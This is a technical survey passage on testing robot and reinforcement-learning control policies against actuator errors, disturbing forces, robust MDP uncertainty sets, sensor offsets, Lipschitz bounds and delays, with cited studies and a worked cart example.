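Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots to drive to a goal, then trained a second policy, the adversary, to add errors to the commands and steer the robots to a different goal at least 0.5 away. A simple robot reached the adversary's goal 11.1 times per 1,000-step episode and its own goal 0.8 times. A robot with two driven wheels and more complex dynamics was harder to redirect, reaching the adversary's goal 5.5 times and its own 4.7 times. Saturation may partly explain these results.

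Some of the two-wheeled robot's policies resisted the attack much better than others. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained 15 policies in addition to the original five and counted how often each issued a command of exactly −1 or 1. The more often a policy did so, the less reward the adversary earned. This is a correlation across 20 policies, which may also have differed in other ways.

If the simulator limits the command after the adversary has changed it, saturation would explain part of the pattern. A positive error has no effect when the policy already commands the maximum of 1, so the adversary can only lower the command. But saturation would not protect against a weak motor. If the motor loses 30 percent of its effectiveness, a policy that commands 0.6 can compensate by raising its command to 0.86, while a policy that already commands 1 cannot compensate.

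Lee and colleagues also warn that on-off control, which constantly switches between extremes, shortens the life of parts through friction and fatigue. They contrast their result with earlier work that found smooth policies more resistant to attacks on observations. A designer who makes a policy smoother to improve its results under sensor offsets could therefore make it easier to attack through its commands.

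The success of these attacks also depends on how well the adversary is trained. The adversary behind the figures above saw only the robot's commands and the distance to the adversary's goal. Another adversary also saw the robot's sensor readings, but it brought the simple robot to the adversary's goal only 6.2 times per episode. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra information acted as noise during training. This adversary could have ignored the readings and done at least as well as the first, so its lower score reflects incomplete learning. A tester who used only this adversary would have overrated the policy.

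### Policies trained only on recorded data

A policy trained by offline reinforcement learning may not know how to recover from the unusual state that follows a disturbed command, because it learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries its own commands. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, compared three offline training methods with three online ones, which learn by interacting with the simulator.

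In one study, each joint of three simulated walking robots had a gain error that stayed constant for the whole episode. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, each joint received between 70 and 130 percent of the torque that the policy commanded. On Ant, the range was 50 to 150 percent. The errors were either random or adversarial. The search for adversarial errors started with 45 to 120 candidate sets of gains, depending on the robot, and combined and altered them over 30 generations to minimise the reward. The table shows the average reward over the three methods in each group. The offline policies in the table learned from recordings of a well-trained policy.

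| Robot | Training | No error | Random gains | Adversarial gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

On HalfCheetah, the offline policies still earned more than the online ones under random gain errors, so a tester using those errors would have preferred them. Under adversarial errors of the same maximum size, the offline policies lost about 94 percent of their reward, compared with 42 percent for the online policies.

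Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are significantly more vulnerable. The results for HalfCheetah and Ant support this, but those for Hopper hardly do, since both groups of policies kept only about 15 percent of their reward. The study measures only reward, so the averages don't distinguish a robot that fell from one that walked slowly.

The researchers chose the size of the gain errors based on where performance collapsed or stopped getting worse, not on motor specifications. The table therefore shows what effects errors of this size can have, but not whether real joints produce such errors.

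Policies withstood errors better when they learned from more varied recordings. On HalfCheetah, policies that learned from a less skilled demonstrator scored only 5,536 without errors but still scored 3,281 under adversarial gains, more than five times as much as policies that learned from the expert. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the less skilled recordings containing more of the states and commands that a robot encounters when something goes wrong.

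Applying adversarial gains to the expert's recorded commands did not solve the problem. HalfCheetah policies trained on the altered recordings scored only 857 on average, even without errors at test time. The recordings contained the new commands but not their effects, so the policies could not learn to recover.

A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe and Kera, 2025), trained policies on clean recordings and then trained them further in the simulator with perturbed commands. This made them more robust than offline training alone and took less training than starting from scratch. The policies were most robust when the perturbations used in training matched those in the test. A tester should therefore include faults that the policy did not train with, since a good result under familiar gain errors may not carry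 over to a delay or a stuck joint.

### Motion that no command can cause

These models all test whether the policy can recover when its commands have the wrong effect, and whether it has enough control authority left to do so. They don't cover false sensor readings or motion that no command could cause, as in the crosswind example.

Changes to actuator commands can imitate some changes to the plant, but only in part. On a flat road and ignoring air resistance, a car loaded from 1,000 to 1,250 kg accelerates as if its engine had lost 20 percent of its force, so a gain of 0.8 reproduces the effect of the extra mass. This no longer works when the driver lifts off the throttle, because a gain error has no effect on a command of zero, while the heavier car still coasts further against air resistance.

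## Disturbing forces and altered dynamics

Wind, collisions and uneven ground can move a plant in ways that its actuators cannot. Errors in the commands can't reproduce all of these effects, so a tester has to apply the disturbances to the plant directly.

### Matched and unmatched disturbances

A small hovercraft has a single fan that can only thrust forwards, and a wind blows across its path. Over a short step of length Δt, its two speeds change as follows:

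forward speed: v′ = v + Δt × (u + w₁ − drag) / m

sideways speed: s′ = s + Δt × w₂ / m

Here u is the thrust, m is the mass, and w₁ and w₂ are the wind's forces along the craft and across it. A headwind of 3 N has the same effect as a 3 N loss of thrust, so 3 N of extra thrust cancels it. Control engineers call this a matched disturbance because it enters the plant through the same channels as the actuators. The side wind is unmatched because u does not appear in the second equation, so testing every possible thrust error would never reveal that the craft drifts off its path.

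For a plant with many actuators, the dynamics often have the form x′ = f₀(x) + Bu + d, where u is the command and each column of B is the direction in which one actuator pushes the state. The disturbance d is called matched if d = Bv for some command v. Subtracting v from u then cancels d.

A matched disturbance can still be too strong for the policy to cancel. If the fan delivers between 0 and 15 N and the craft needs 10 N to cruise, the policy can cancel a headwind of up to 5 N or a tailwind of up to 10 N. A stronger tailwind speeds the craft up, because the fan cannot push backwards.

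A policy can often limit the effect of an unmatched disturbance over several steps. For example, when a cart balances a pole, the only motor drives the cart. If someone pushes the pole to the right, the motor can't cancel the push directly, but the policy can drive the cart to the right until it is back under the pole. This keeps the pole up but leaves the cart moving, and it may run out of track.

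Forces can also imitate altered physical parameters, including cases that a weak throttle could not reproduce. With 2,500 N of engine force and no drag, a car whose mass has risen from 1,000 to 1,250 kg accelerates as the lighter car would with an extra 500 N holding it back. When it coasts against 400 N of drag, it slows down as the lighter car would with an extra 80 N pushing it forwards. Under 8,000 N of braking, the equivalent forward push is 1,600 N. A test that allows forces of up to 500 N would cover the extra mass during this acceleration but not during hard braking.

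### A worst case over many plants

A robust decision process represents both disturbing forces and altered parameters with a set of possible transition functions, and values a policy by its return under the worst one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed this model because engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and small estimation errors can badly degrade a policy that treats the estimates as exact.

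Let P(s, a) be the set of distributions over next states that the test allows when the plant is in state s and receives the command a. The worst-case return of a finished policy then satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × min over p in P(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The formula takes a separate minimum for every state and command, which is correct only if nature, the imaginary player that picks the dynamics, can make a new choice for each pair. Iyengar describes this assumption as a form of independence, in which nature's choice for one state and command does not limit its later choices. It is called rectangularity because any allowed horizontal coordinate in a rectangle can be combined with any allowed vertical one.

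Rectangularity makes the worst case solvable because nature's choice of distributions becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) builds this process by keeping the same states, making the allowed distributions nature's actions, and setting nature's reward to the negative of the policy's. The tester can then solve it with the same repeated sweeps that find the worst sensor offsets. When the sets of allowed distributions come from statistical confidence regions, Iyengar finds that computing the best policy takes only modestly more computation than for an ordinary process.

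Without rectangularity, evaluating even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément shows this with a plant that has no choice of commands and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home state. Nature picks the transition probabilities, but the probabilities of entering any given state must add up to 1 across all the states the plant could come from, so nature cannot choose them separately for each state.

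Nature minimizes the return by keeping the plant away from home for as long as possible. The lowest conceivable return requires a tour that visits every other state exactly once before coming home. Checking whether nature can achieve that return therefore means checking whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

### Fixed parameters and fresh choices

A rectangular uncertainty set allows the worst case to be chosen separately in each state, which suits a gusty wind better than an unknown mass. If a robot may weigh between 10 and 12 kg, its true mass is the same in every state. But a rectangular set allows it to weigh 10 kg when someone shoves it, so that it moves further, and 12 kg a moment later when it has to stop. No real robot does this, so the calculated worst case can be much worse than the true one.

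A two-state example from Grand-Clément shows how large the gap can be. The plant starts in state A, has only one command, and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One transition model always sends it to A, another always sends it to B, and nature may also mix the two. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Nature's choice | Return |
|---|---|
| Always send the plant to A | 100 |
| Always send it to B | 99 |
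| Send it to A or B with equal probability at every step | 50 |
| Alternate between B and A | 0 |

No fixed mixture brings the return noticeably below 50, but an adversary that switches at every step brings it to 0. The table also shows that the two extreme models barely reduce the return, and the worst fixed model is between them, so testing a robot only at its lightest and heaviest loads can miss the load at which it fails.

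For a policy without memory, letting an adversary choose new dynamics at every step is equivalent to assuming rectangularity. Grand-Clément proves that an adversary that sees the current state and command and changes the dynamics at every step does exactly as much harm as the worst fixed model in the smallest such rectangular set that contains the original set. A tester who lets a simulated mass vary at every step has therefore assumed rectangularity.

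The difference also matters for policies that learn about the plant while they run. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two commands leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the plant then returns to the start. The policy does not know which command is which. If γ is 0.99, the best policy without memory flips a coin each time and guarantees a return of about 24.9. A policy with memory flips the coin once, remembers the result and chooses correctly from then on, which guarantees about 49.3. If the commands can swap effects on every visit, memory does not help and the guarantee falls back to 24.9.

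A test that changes the payload mass at every step understates how well a controller that estimates the mass would handle a real payload. The tester should instead draw a mass at the start of each run and keep it fixed until the end.

For one or two fixed parameters, the tester can simulate a grid of values instead of using a rectangular set. Simulating masses from 1,000 to 1,250 kg in steps of 10 kg takes only 26 runs from each starting condition if the simulation has no randomness. A grid becomes impractical when many parameters vary together, since ten parameters with 26 values each would need more than 10¹⁴ runs.

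Researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) lets all transition probabilities depend on a small number of shared factors, so nature cannot change one state's dynamics without affecting others. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes a trade-off in which weaker forms of rectangularity restrict nature more and give a less pessimistic return, but make the calculation harder.

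### Training against an adversary that pushes

A walking robot has too many states to compute the exact worst case by sweeping through them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a second neural network that learns where and when to push. They reasoned that differences between a simulator and reality act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion.

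The policy and the adversary both observe the true state at every step. The policy sends commands to the motors, and the adversary applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. The researchers hold the adversary fixed while they improve the policy for a number of iterations, then hold the policy fixed while they improve the adversary, and repeat. They expected that a policy trained against an adversary that never changed would learn to resist only that adversary.

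The table lists where the forces acted in each simulation. The last two columns give the reward of each method's best policy without disturbances.

| Robot | The policy controls | The adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | The cart | The centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Six joints | The torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
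| Swimmer | Two joints | The centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Three joints | The foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2D | Six joints | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Many of these forces are unmatched. While Hopper is in the air, its joints can change its posture but not the path of its centre of mass, whereas a push on the foot changes that path immediately. The adversary learned to use this by pushing horizontally against Hopper's motion in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward to reduce friction.

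On the pendulum, the adversary pushed a tilted pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The policy then had to speed up the cart to keep the pole upright, which could take the cart out of bounds. A push in the opposite direction would have been easier to handle, because the policy would only have had to slow the cart.

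Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. They report that adversarial training gave a higher average reward on all four walking and swimming tasks, even without disturbances. The benefit was smaller when comparing only the best policies from each method. Adversarial training gained about 7 percent on HalfCheetah and 8 percent on Walker2D but lost slightly on Swimmer and Hopper. Its main advantage may therefore be that fewer training runs go wrong, which matters less to someone who can train many policies and keep the best.

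The researchers then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. This is the right procedure for a safety test because the adversary can look for that policy's own weaknesses. The adversarially trained policies did better, but they had trained against similar adversaries. They also kept more of their reward in tests with altered mass and friction, which is stronger evidence of general robustness because training had varied neither. All these tests were run in simulation and measured reward, not violations of a safety constraint.

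The size of the allowed force strongly affects the outcome. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the policy from completing its task.

Later work mainly changed how the adversary trains. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) uses a group of adversaries instead of one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) restrains the adversary so that the task gets harder gradually, and reports better results than earlier methods on two tasks.

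Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe two other changes. In fictitious self-play, the adversary sometimes uses an average of its past strategies, so the policy cannot prepare only for the latest one. In the semi-cooperative version, the adversary also earns a reward for keeping its disturbances small:

adversary's reward = α × reward for small disturbances − (1 − α) × policy's reward

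The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The three researchers cite an earlier comparison that found combining both changes worked best for coping with a changed environment. The reward for small disturbances is useful in training, but it can weaken a safety test. An adversary that trades some harm for a gentler push no longer searches for the worst case within the bound, so a policy may survive it and still fail under a stronger push that the bound allows.

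### Moving the plant before or after the policy observes it

A tester can also move the plant directly to another state instead of applying a force. A current-state perturbation moves the plant just before it responds to a command, and a next-state perturbation moves it just afterwards. Only with a next-state perturbation can the policy observe the move before its next command takes effect.

Schott and colleagues illustrate both with an autonomous car that decides to change lanes. Moving the surrounding cars before the manoeuvre begins can make the car steer into a space that is no longer free. If the surrounding cars move only after the manoeuvre, the policy observes their new positions and can plan around them.

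The difference between shifting the state before and after the plant responds depends on how much the state can change in one step. For a plant that follows x′ = Ax + Bu, a shift of w before the response changes the next state by Aw, while the same shift after the response changes it by w. In a drone whose controller runs 50 times a second, A changes most quantities very little in one step, so the two tests give nearly the same result. If the policy chooses a new manoeuvre only once a second, it can take a full second to react to a current-state perturbation, and a car at 30 m/s travels 30 m in that time.

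Changing position directly can easily produce unrealistic motion. Shifting a drone by 0.1 m in one 0.02-second step would take an acceleration of 500 m/s², about fifty times gravity. A real gust changes the drone's speed first and its position only gradually. To represent a gust, a tester should therefore change the speed, or apply a force over many steps, with a size and duration based on gust standards.

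One way to choose the new state uses the critic, a neural network that many training methods produce alongside the policy and that estimates the future return from each state. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier calculate the direction in which a small change to the observation reduces this estimate fastest:

x̃ = x − ε × ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

Here x is the current observation, V(x) is the critic's estimate, ∇V(x) is its gradient and ε is the size of the change. The researchers then set the simulator to a true state that would produce the observation x̃.

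They prefer the critic to the policy network because an attack on the policy network finds states where the choice of command is uncertain, and those states may be safe whatever the policy does. The method also avoids training an adversary, and they report that it is faster than earlier methods and makes policies more robust. Its usefulness as a test depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly gives a dangerous state a high value, the search will steer away from the failure the tester wants to find.

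### Other drivers and opponents

Disturbances can also come from other vehicles, robots or people, which the policy encounters as part of the plant's dynamics. Schott and colleagues accordingly treat a change in the speed of surrounding cars during a lane change as a perturbation of the transition function. Such a change can make the maneuver harder even when the policy's sensors and actuators work perfectly.

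In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) tested two neural networks that drove a simulated car behind another vehicle. They trained an adversary to drive the vehicle in front and rewarded it for causing a collision. This revealed weaknesses in both networks that ordinary simulated driving had not.

When a test uses another driver as the disturbance, its bound must limit both what that driver may do, such as how hard it may brake, and the starting distance between the cars. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard, but the rear car starts braking half a second later. The rear car needs 15 m more to stop, so if the gap is only 10 m, no policy can prevent the collision. Some researchers therefore adjust their attacks to keep the task solvable.

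An opponent can also defeat a policy without blocking it physically. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents to play against simulated humanoid robots that had already learned two-player games. The opponents controlled only their own bodies and could not directly alter the other robot's sensor readings. In a game where one robot has to run past another, the adversarial opponent won most matches by collapsing on the ground in odd poses instead of standing in the way, and the runner often fell over.

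The researchers then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner did much better against the adversarial opponent but worse against a normal one. This suggests that accurate readings of the opponent's strange poses had disrupted the runner's behaviour. The failure resembles one caused by a sensor offset, in that the policy responds badly to unusual inputs. However, no check for false readings could have caught it, because the readings were accurate.

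## When a sensor error and an actuator error are interchangeable

A sensor error and an actuator error can have the same immediate effect, because in both cases the plant receives a command that differs from the one the policy would issue for the true state. For a policy without memory, a test with actuator perturbations can therefore cover sensor offsets if the actuator errors are large enough. A test with sensor offsets, however, does not generally cover actuator errors.

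### From a sensor offset to a command error

Suppose the policy's command changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input:

‖π(a) − π(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for any two readings a and b

The bars stand for the size of a vector. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) uses this definition for neural networks and calls L a Lipschitz bound. For a controller that multiplies a single reading by a gain K, L is the size of K.

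Suppose also that a perfect sensor would show the state x itself. An actuator adversary can then copy a sensor adversary step by step:

1. The sensor adversary adds an offset δ of size at most ε, so the policy issues π(x + δ).
2. The actuator adversary leaves the reading accurate, so the policy issues π(x). It then adds η = π(x + δ) − π(x) to the command.
3. The sum is π(x + δ), so the plant receives the same command in both cases and moves to the same next state.
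4. By the definition of L, the size of η is at most Lε.

Since the next state is the same, the argument applies again at the next step, and so on to the end of the run. An actuator adversary with bound Lε can therefore produce every run that sensor offsets up to ε can cause, so a policy that survives all actuator errors up to Lε also survives all sensor offsets up to ε.

The inclusion holds whether the tester adds the actuator error before or after saturation. Saturation never increases the distance between two commands, so Lε is enough in both cases. But the actuator adversary must be free to choose a new error at every step, based on the true state. A test that applies only constant biases or random noise to the commands does not cover the sensor adversary.

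The proof treats the policy and the rule for choosing offsets as a single new policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* does the same, and its bound on lost return also depends on how far an offset can shift the policy's actions.

For a stochastic policy, L can instead limit how much the command probabilities change per unit of offset. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* uses this version to bound the safety cost that an attack at one step can add. The bound grows with L and ε. It also depends on how easily the plant can enter an unsafe state from its current state, so a policy can reduce its exposure by keeping the plant well away from unsafe states.

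An actuator adversary can still reproduce the effect of the sensor offsets, but it may need to see each command before changing it. Suppose a policy stays or moves with equal probability, and a sensor offset raises the probability of staying to 0.6. An adversary that sees the commands can get the same result by changing one "move" in five to "stay", which affects 10 percent of all steps. Without seeing them, it would have to replace 20 percent of all commands with "stay".

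### Policies for which L is too large to help

The inclusion is useful only if the tester knows a reasonably small value of L. Barbara and colleagues note that computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard. Searching for the pair of readings that changes the command most gives a lower bound, which is unsafe to use here because the search may have missed a worse pair. The tester needs a proven upper bound, such as the product of the largest gain of each layer, but this can be far above the true value, in which case the actuator test is much harsher than the sensor test it replaces.

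Barbara and colleagues trained two kinds of policy to swing a pendulum up and balance it with a torque of at most 1 N·m in either direction. One was an ordinary network, which learned sharp boundaries where the torque changes sign. The other was a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound of 4. Without disturbances, the two scored almost the same, at −153 and −157. When an adversary shifted the readings by up to 0.11, only the Lipschitz-bounded policy kept the pendulum upright.

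With a bound of 4, an offset of 0.11 shifts the network's output by at most 0.44. If that output is the torque, an actuator test with errors up to 0.44 N·m covers the sensor test. For the ordinary network, a tiny offset near a boundary can reverse the torque from 1 to −1 N·m. An actuator adversary would need a bound of 2 N·m to produce the same change, and that bound would give it full control of the motor. No policy could pass that actuator test, so it is not a useful substitute for the sensor test. The same applies to any deterministic policy that picks from a list of commands, because its output jumps whenever its choice changes.

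A lower L does not always make a better policy. Barbara and colleagues found that limiting L to 3 harmed performance on the pendulum task, probably because the best policy for that task is not smooth. How the bound was enforced also mattered. In the video game Pong, two methods with loose bounds never produced a winning policy when the bound was 20 or less, and the networks' estimated L was far below the bound.

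For some plants, a policy has to react more and more sharply as the plant gets further from its target. Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, analyse one such plant, which Freeman constructed and which has two state variables. A continuous policy without memory can bring it to rest from any starting point if the readings are exact. But even if the sensor errors are arbitrarily small, no such policy can rule out the state growing to infinity in finite time.

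Freeman's plant rotates the direction of a command's push by an angle, in radians, equal to the square of the distance from the target. At a distance of 100, a reading that is 0.016 too high changes this angle by about half a turn, so the policy pushes the wrong way. At a distance of 1,000, an error of 0.0016 has the same effect. The policy must also push harder at greater distances, so it has no finite L.

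Sanfelice and Teel solve the problem with a controller that stores the direction of its push. It sets the strength of the push from the measured distance, which a small error hardly affects. The controller reverses direction if the measured distance grows to more than twice its value at the last switch.

Actuator errors are easier to handle in theory. In *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004) design policies for a broad class of plants so that bounded actuator errors cause only bounded deviations. For sensor errors, they claim only that the policies tolerate small ones. On Freeman's plant, a continuous policy without memory that resists actuator errors in this way cannot have a finite L. If it did, the inclusion would make it resist bounded sensor errors too, which Freeman's result rules out.

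Tests can easily miss this weakness. Sanfelice and Teel note that if a continuous policy works with exact readings, it always tolerates small enough sensor errors when it starts from a limited set of points. A tester who starts every run close to the target may therefore see no failures.

### Commands that no false reading can cause

The inclusion does not work in reverse because a sensor adversary can only provoke commands that the policy would issue for some reading within the bound. A robot with two driven wheels shows the difference. Its policy reads the heading error θ and sets the wheel speeds in metres per second:

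left = 0.5 + 0.2θ

right = 0.5 − 0.2θ

If the true heading error is 0 and the sensor is wrong by up to 0.5 rad, each wheel's speed shifts by up to 0.1 m/s. But the two speeds always add up to 1 m/s, so the robot turns without speeding up. An actuator adversary with a bound of 0.1 m/s per wheel can set both wheels to 0.6 m/s. Only the actuator adversary can therefore violate a safety rule that caps the robot's forward speed at 0.55 m/s.

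For a linear policy u = −Ky, where K is now a matrix, the effect of a sensor offset depends on its direction. The smallest and largest singular values of K, σ_min and σ_max, are its gains in the least and most sensitive directions, so an offset of size ε shifts the commands by between σ_min ε and σ_max ε. L equals σ_max. If K is square and invertible, the sensor adversary can produce every command shift up to σ_min ε, so a sensor test also covers actuator errors up to that size. The two kinds of error are fully interchangeable when σ_min and σ_max are equal, which is always true for a policy with one reading and one command.

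### A worked example with one state

Even when the errors are interchangeable, tests with fixed bounds can give opposite results. The following plant is invented, and all the figures for it come from the author's arithmetic, not from an experiment. A cart should stay at a target position. Its distance from the target is x, in metres, and the policy commands a speed u every T = 0.1 seconds:

x′ = x + T(u + η)

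u = −K(x + δ)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x′ = (1 − TK)x − TKδ + Tη

The sensor offset δ may be up to 0.3 m, and the actuator error η may be up to 0.3 m/s. An offset of δ has the same effect as an actuator error of −Kδ.

To find the worst case, start at x = 0 and let r be the size of 1 − TK. Each error moves the cart once, and this displacement then shrinks by the factor r at every later step. The adversary does the most harm by choosing the signs so that all the displacements add up. The total approaches

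worst sensor error = TK × 0.3 / (1 − r)

worst actuator error = T × 0.3 / (1 − r)

With K = 2, r is 0.8, so the worst distances are 0.06/0.2 = 0.30 m for the sensor error and 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 m for the actuator error. With K = 15, 1 − TK is −0.5, so r is 0.5 and the worst distances are 0.45/0.5 = 0.90 m for the sensor error and 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 m for the actuator error.

| K | Worst distance, sensor offsets | Worst distance, actuator errors | Worst pattern |
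|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 m | 0.60 m | Constant |
| 2 | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | Constant |
| 10 | 0.30 m | 0.03 m | Any, since only the last error counts |
| 15 | 0.90 m | 0.06 m | Sign changes at every step |
| 19 | 5.70 m | 0.30 m | Sign changes at every step |

If the cart must stay within 0.5 m of the target, K = 0.5 passes the sensor test and fails the actuator test, while K = 15 does the opposite. A designer who ran only the actuator test and kept raising K to improve the result would find that K = 10 looked excellent and that even K = 15 looked better than K = 2.

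The inclusion gives the right bound in every row. At K = 15, sensor offsets of 0.3 m correspond to actuator errors of 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m/s. For errors of that size, the actuator formula gives 0.1 × 4.5/0.5 = 0.90 m, which matches the sensor test. Because sensor and actuator bounds have different units, comparing 0.3 m with 0.3 m/s requires converting one into the other using K.

The pattern of the errors also matters. At K = 15, a constant offset of 0.3 m moves the cart by up to 0.45 m before it settles 0.30 m from the target. A tester who tried only constant offsets would therefore never see the cart exceed the 0.5 m limit.

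Saturation changes the result again. With the worst sensor offsets at K = 15, the policy commands up to 18 m/s. If the motor can deliver only 2 m/s, the worst sensor offsets move the cart by 0.37 m instead of 0.90 m, which is within its 0.5 m limit. The worst actuator errors still move it by 0.06 m, because the policy's commands then never exceed 1.2 m/s, which the motor can deliver.

### Controllers that remember past readings

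The proof assumed that the command depends only on the current reading. A controller with an integral term breaks this assumption. Suppose the cart's controller keeps a running sum z of its readings:

z′ = z + T(x + δ)

u = −K(x + δ) − K_I z

With K = 2 and K_I = 1, this loop is stable, so z and x stop changing when the errors are constant. The running sum stops changing only if x + δ = 0, and the cart stops only if u + η = 0. The first condition gives x = −δ, and the two together give z = η/K_I.

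As in the cruise-control example, the integral term removes only the actuator error. Under a constant actuator bias of 0.3 m/s, z settles at 0.3 and the cart returns to the target, instead of staying 0.15 m away as it would with K = 2 alone. A constant sensor offset of 0.3 m keeps the cart 0.3 m from the target with or without the integral term.

To reproduce the effect of this sensor offset, an actuator adversary has to counteract the integral term, which now receives accurate readings. The difference between the two running sums grows by 0.3 every second, so the actuator error must grow from 0.6 m/s to 18.6 m/s in the first minute. As the run continues, the required error eventually exceeds any fixed actuator bound.

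Actuator errors within a fixed bound can push the cart away for a while, but they cannot keep it on one side. With accurate readings, the running sum z is T times the sum of all past signed distances from the target. This sum stays bounded because the loop is stable, so the cart's average signed distance approaches zero over a long run. The cart could therefore violate a safety rule against staying too close to a wall on one side under a constant sensor offset, yet satisfy it in a long actuator test.

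The state estimator can also have memory. A gyroscope measures turning rate, and many robots add up its readings to estimate their heading. A constant bias of 0.01 rad/s causes a heading error of 0.6 rad, or 34 degrees, after 60 seconds. If a robot travels at 1 m/s and keeps its estimated heading at zero, it will then be about 17 m to the side of its intended path. Multiplying the 0.01 rad/s by the policy's sensitivity to heading would greatly underestimate the command error, because that error keeps growing.

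The inclusion still holds if the influence of old readings on the controller's commands fades fast enough. In a linear controller, each past reading contributes to the current command with some weight. An offset of up to ε in each reading can shift the command by at most ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, so this sum replaces L.

The smoothing estimator described earlier, which gives each new reading a weight of 10 percent, has weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. They add up to 1, so the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. The estimator that computes speed from successive positions has weights of 50 and −50 per second, whose sizes add up to 100. For the gyroscope, every reading keeps its full weight forever, so the sum grows without limit. If the robot also has an accurate compass and uses it to correct its heading with a time constant of 10 seconds, the gyroscope bias causes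 an error of at most 0.1 rad.

### Delays

A constant delay has the same effect in the sensors as in the actuators, even if the controller has memory. For example, with a three-step sensor delay, the policy receives the reading from step 10 at step 13, and its command takes effect immediately. With a three-step actuator delay, the policy receives that reading at step 10, but its command takes effect at step 13. In both cases, the command that acts on the plant at step 13 depends on readings up to step 10.

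*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) treats sensor and actuator delays in a common framework. It shows that a decision process with constant or random delays can be reduced to one without delays that differs only in having more states. The method also allows for costs that arrive late, as long as the calculation discounts them properly.

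Sensor and actuator delays add up, so a tester can put the entire delay wherever it is easiest to simulate. In the worked example without an integral term, a total delay of one step makes the cart unstable at K = 15. At K = 2, the cart stays stable with a total delay of up to seven steps (0.7 seconds) and becomes unstable at eight.

Barbara and colleagues also tested their pendulum policies with a two-step (0.1-second) delay. The ordinary network failed to keep the pendulum upright, but the one with a Lipschitz bound of 4 succeeded. The result applies equally whether the delay comes from a slow sensor or a slow motor.

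The equivalence holds only if all sensors have the same delay and the policy doesn't use a clock. If a camera is slower than a gyroscope, the policy combines readings from different moments, which a motor delay doesn't reproduce. A policy with a clock would combine old readings with the current time. The first few steps can still differ, because a slow sensor leaves the policy without a reading, while a slow actuator leaves the plant without a command. If the delay varies at random, readings may arrive out of order or two at a time, and the simple counting argument no longer works.

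### Guarantees for motors that do not extend to sensors

Control engineers have known since the 1970s that a controller can tolerate large errors in its actuators and very little error elsewhere. The best-known case is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which controls a plant with linear dynamics whose states are all measured. The designer sets a penalty on the squares of the states x and commands u, and a formula gives the matrix K for which u = −Kx minimises the total penalty over time.

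Postlethwaite (2000) lists LQR's continuous-time guarantees in an email, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*. The plant remains stable if the strength of the command in each actuator channel falls by up to 50 percent or rises without limit. The loop also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees in each channel. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, lists the same limits and adds that the penalty must not contain terms that multiply a state by a command.

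A lag of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle at the frequency where a signal returns around the loop with its original strength. If this frequency is one cycle per second, the loop tolerates a delay of about 0.17 seconds, but at ten cycles per second, only about 0.017 seconds. A loop can therefore meet the guarantee and still tolerate only a very small delay.

Controllers that run on computers act at intervals, which weakens the guarantees. Postlethwaite says that the margins approach those of continuous time as the sampling rate increases. The cart in the worked example becomes unstable at K = 20 when it receives a command every 0.1 seconds. If K is 10, a motor that delivers twice the commanded speed brings the cart to this limit. With a command every 0.01 seconds, the limit on K rises to 200.

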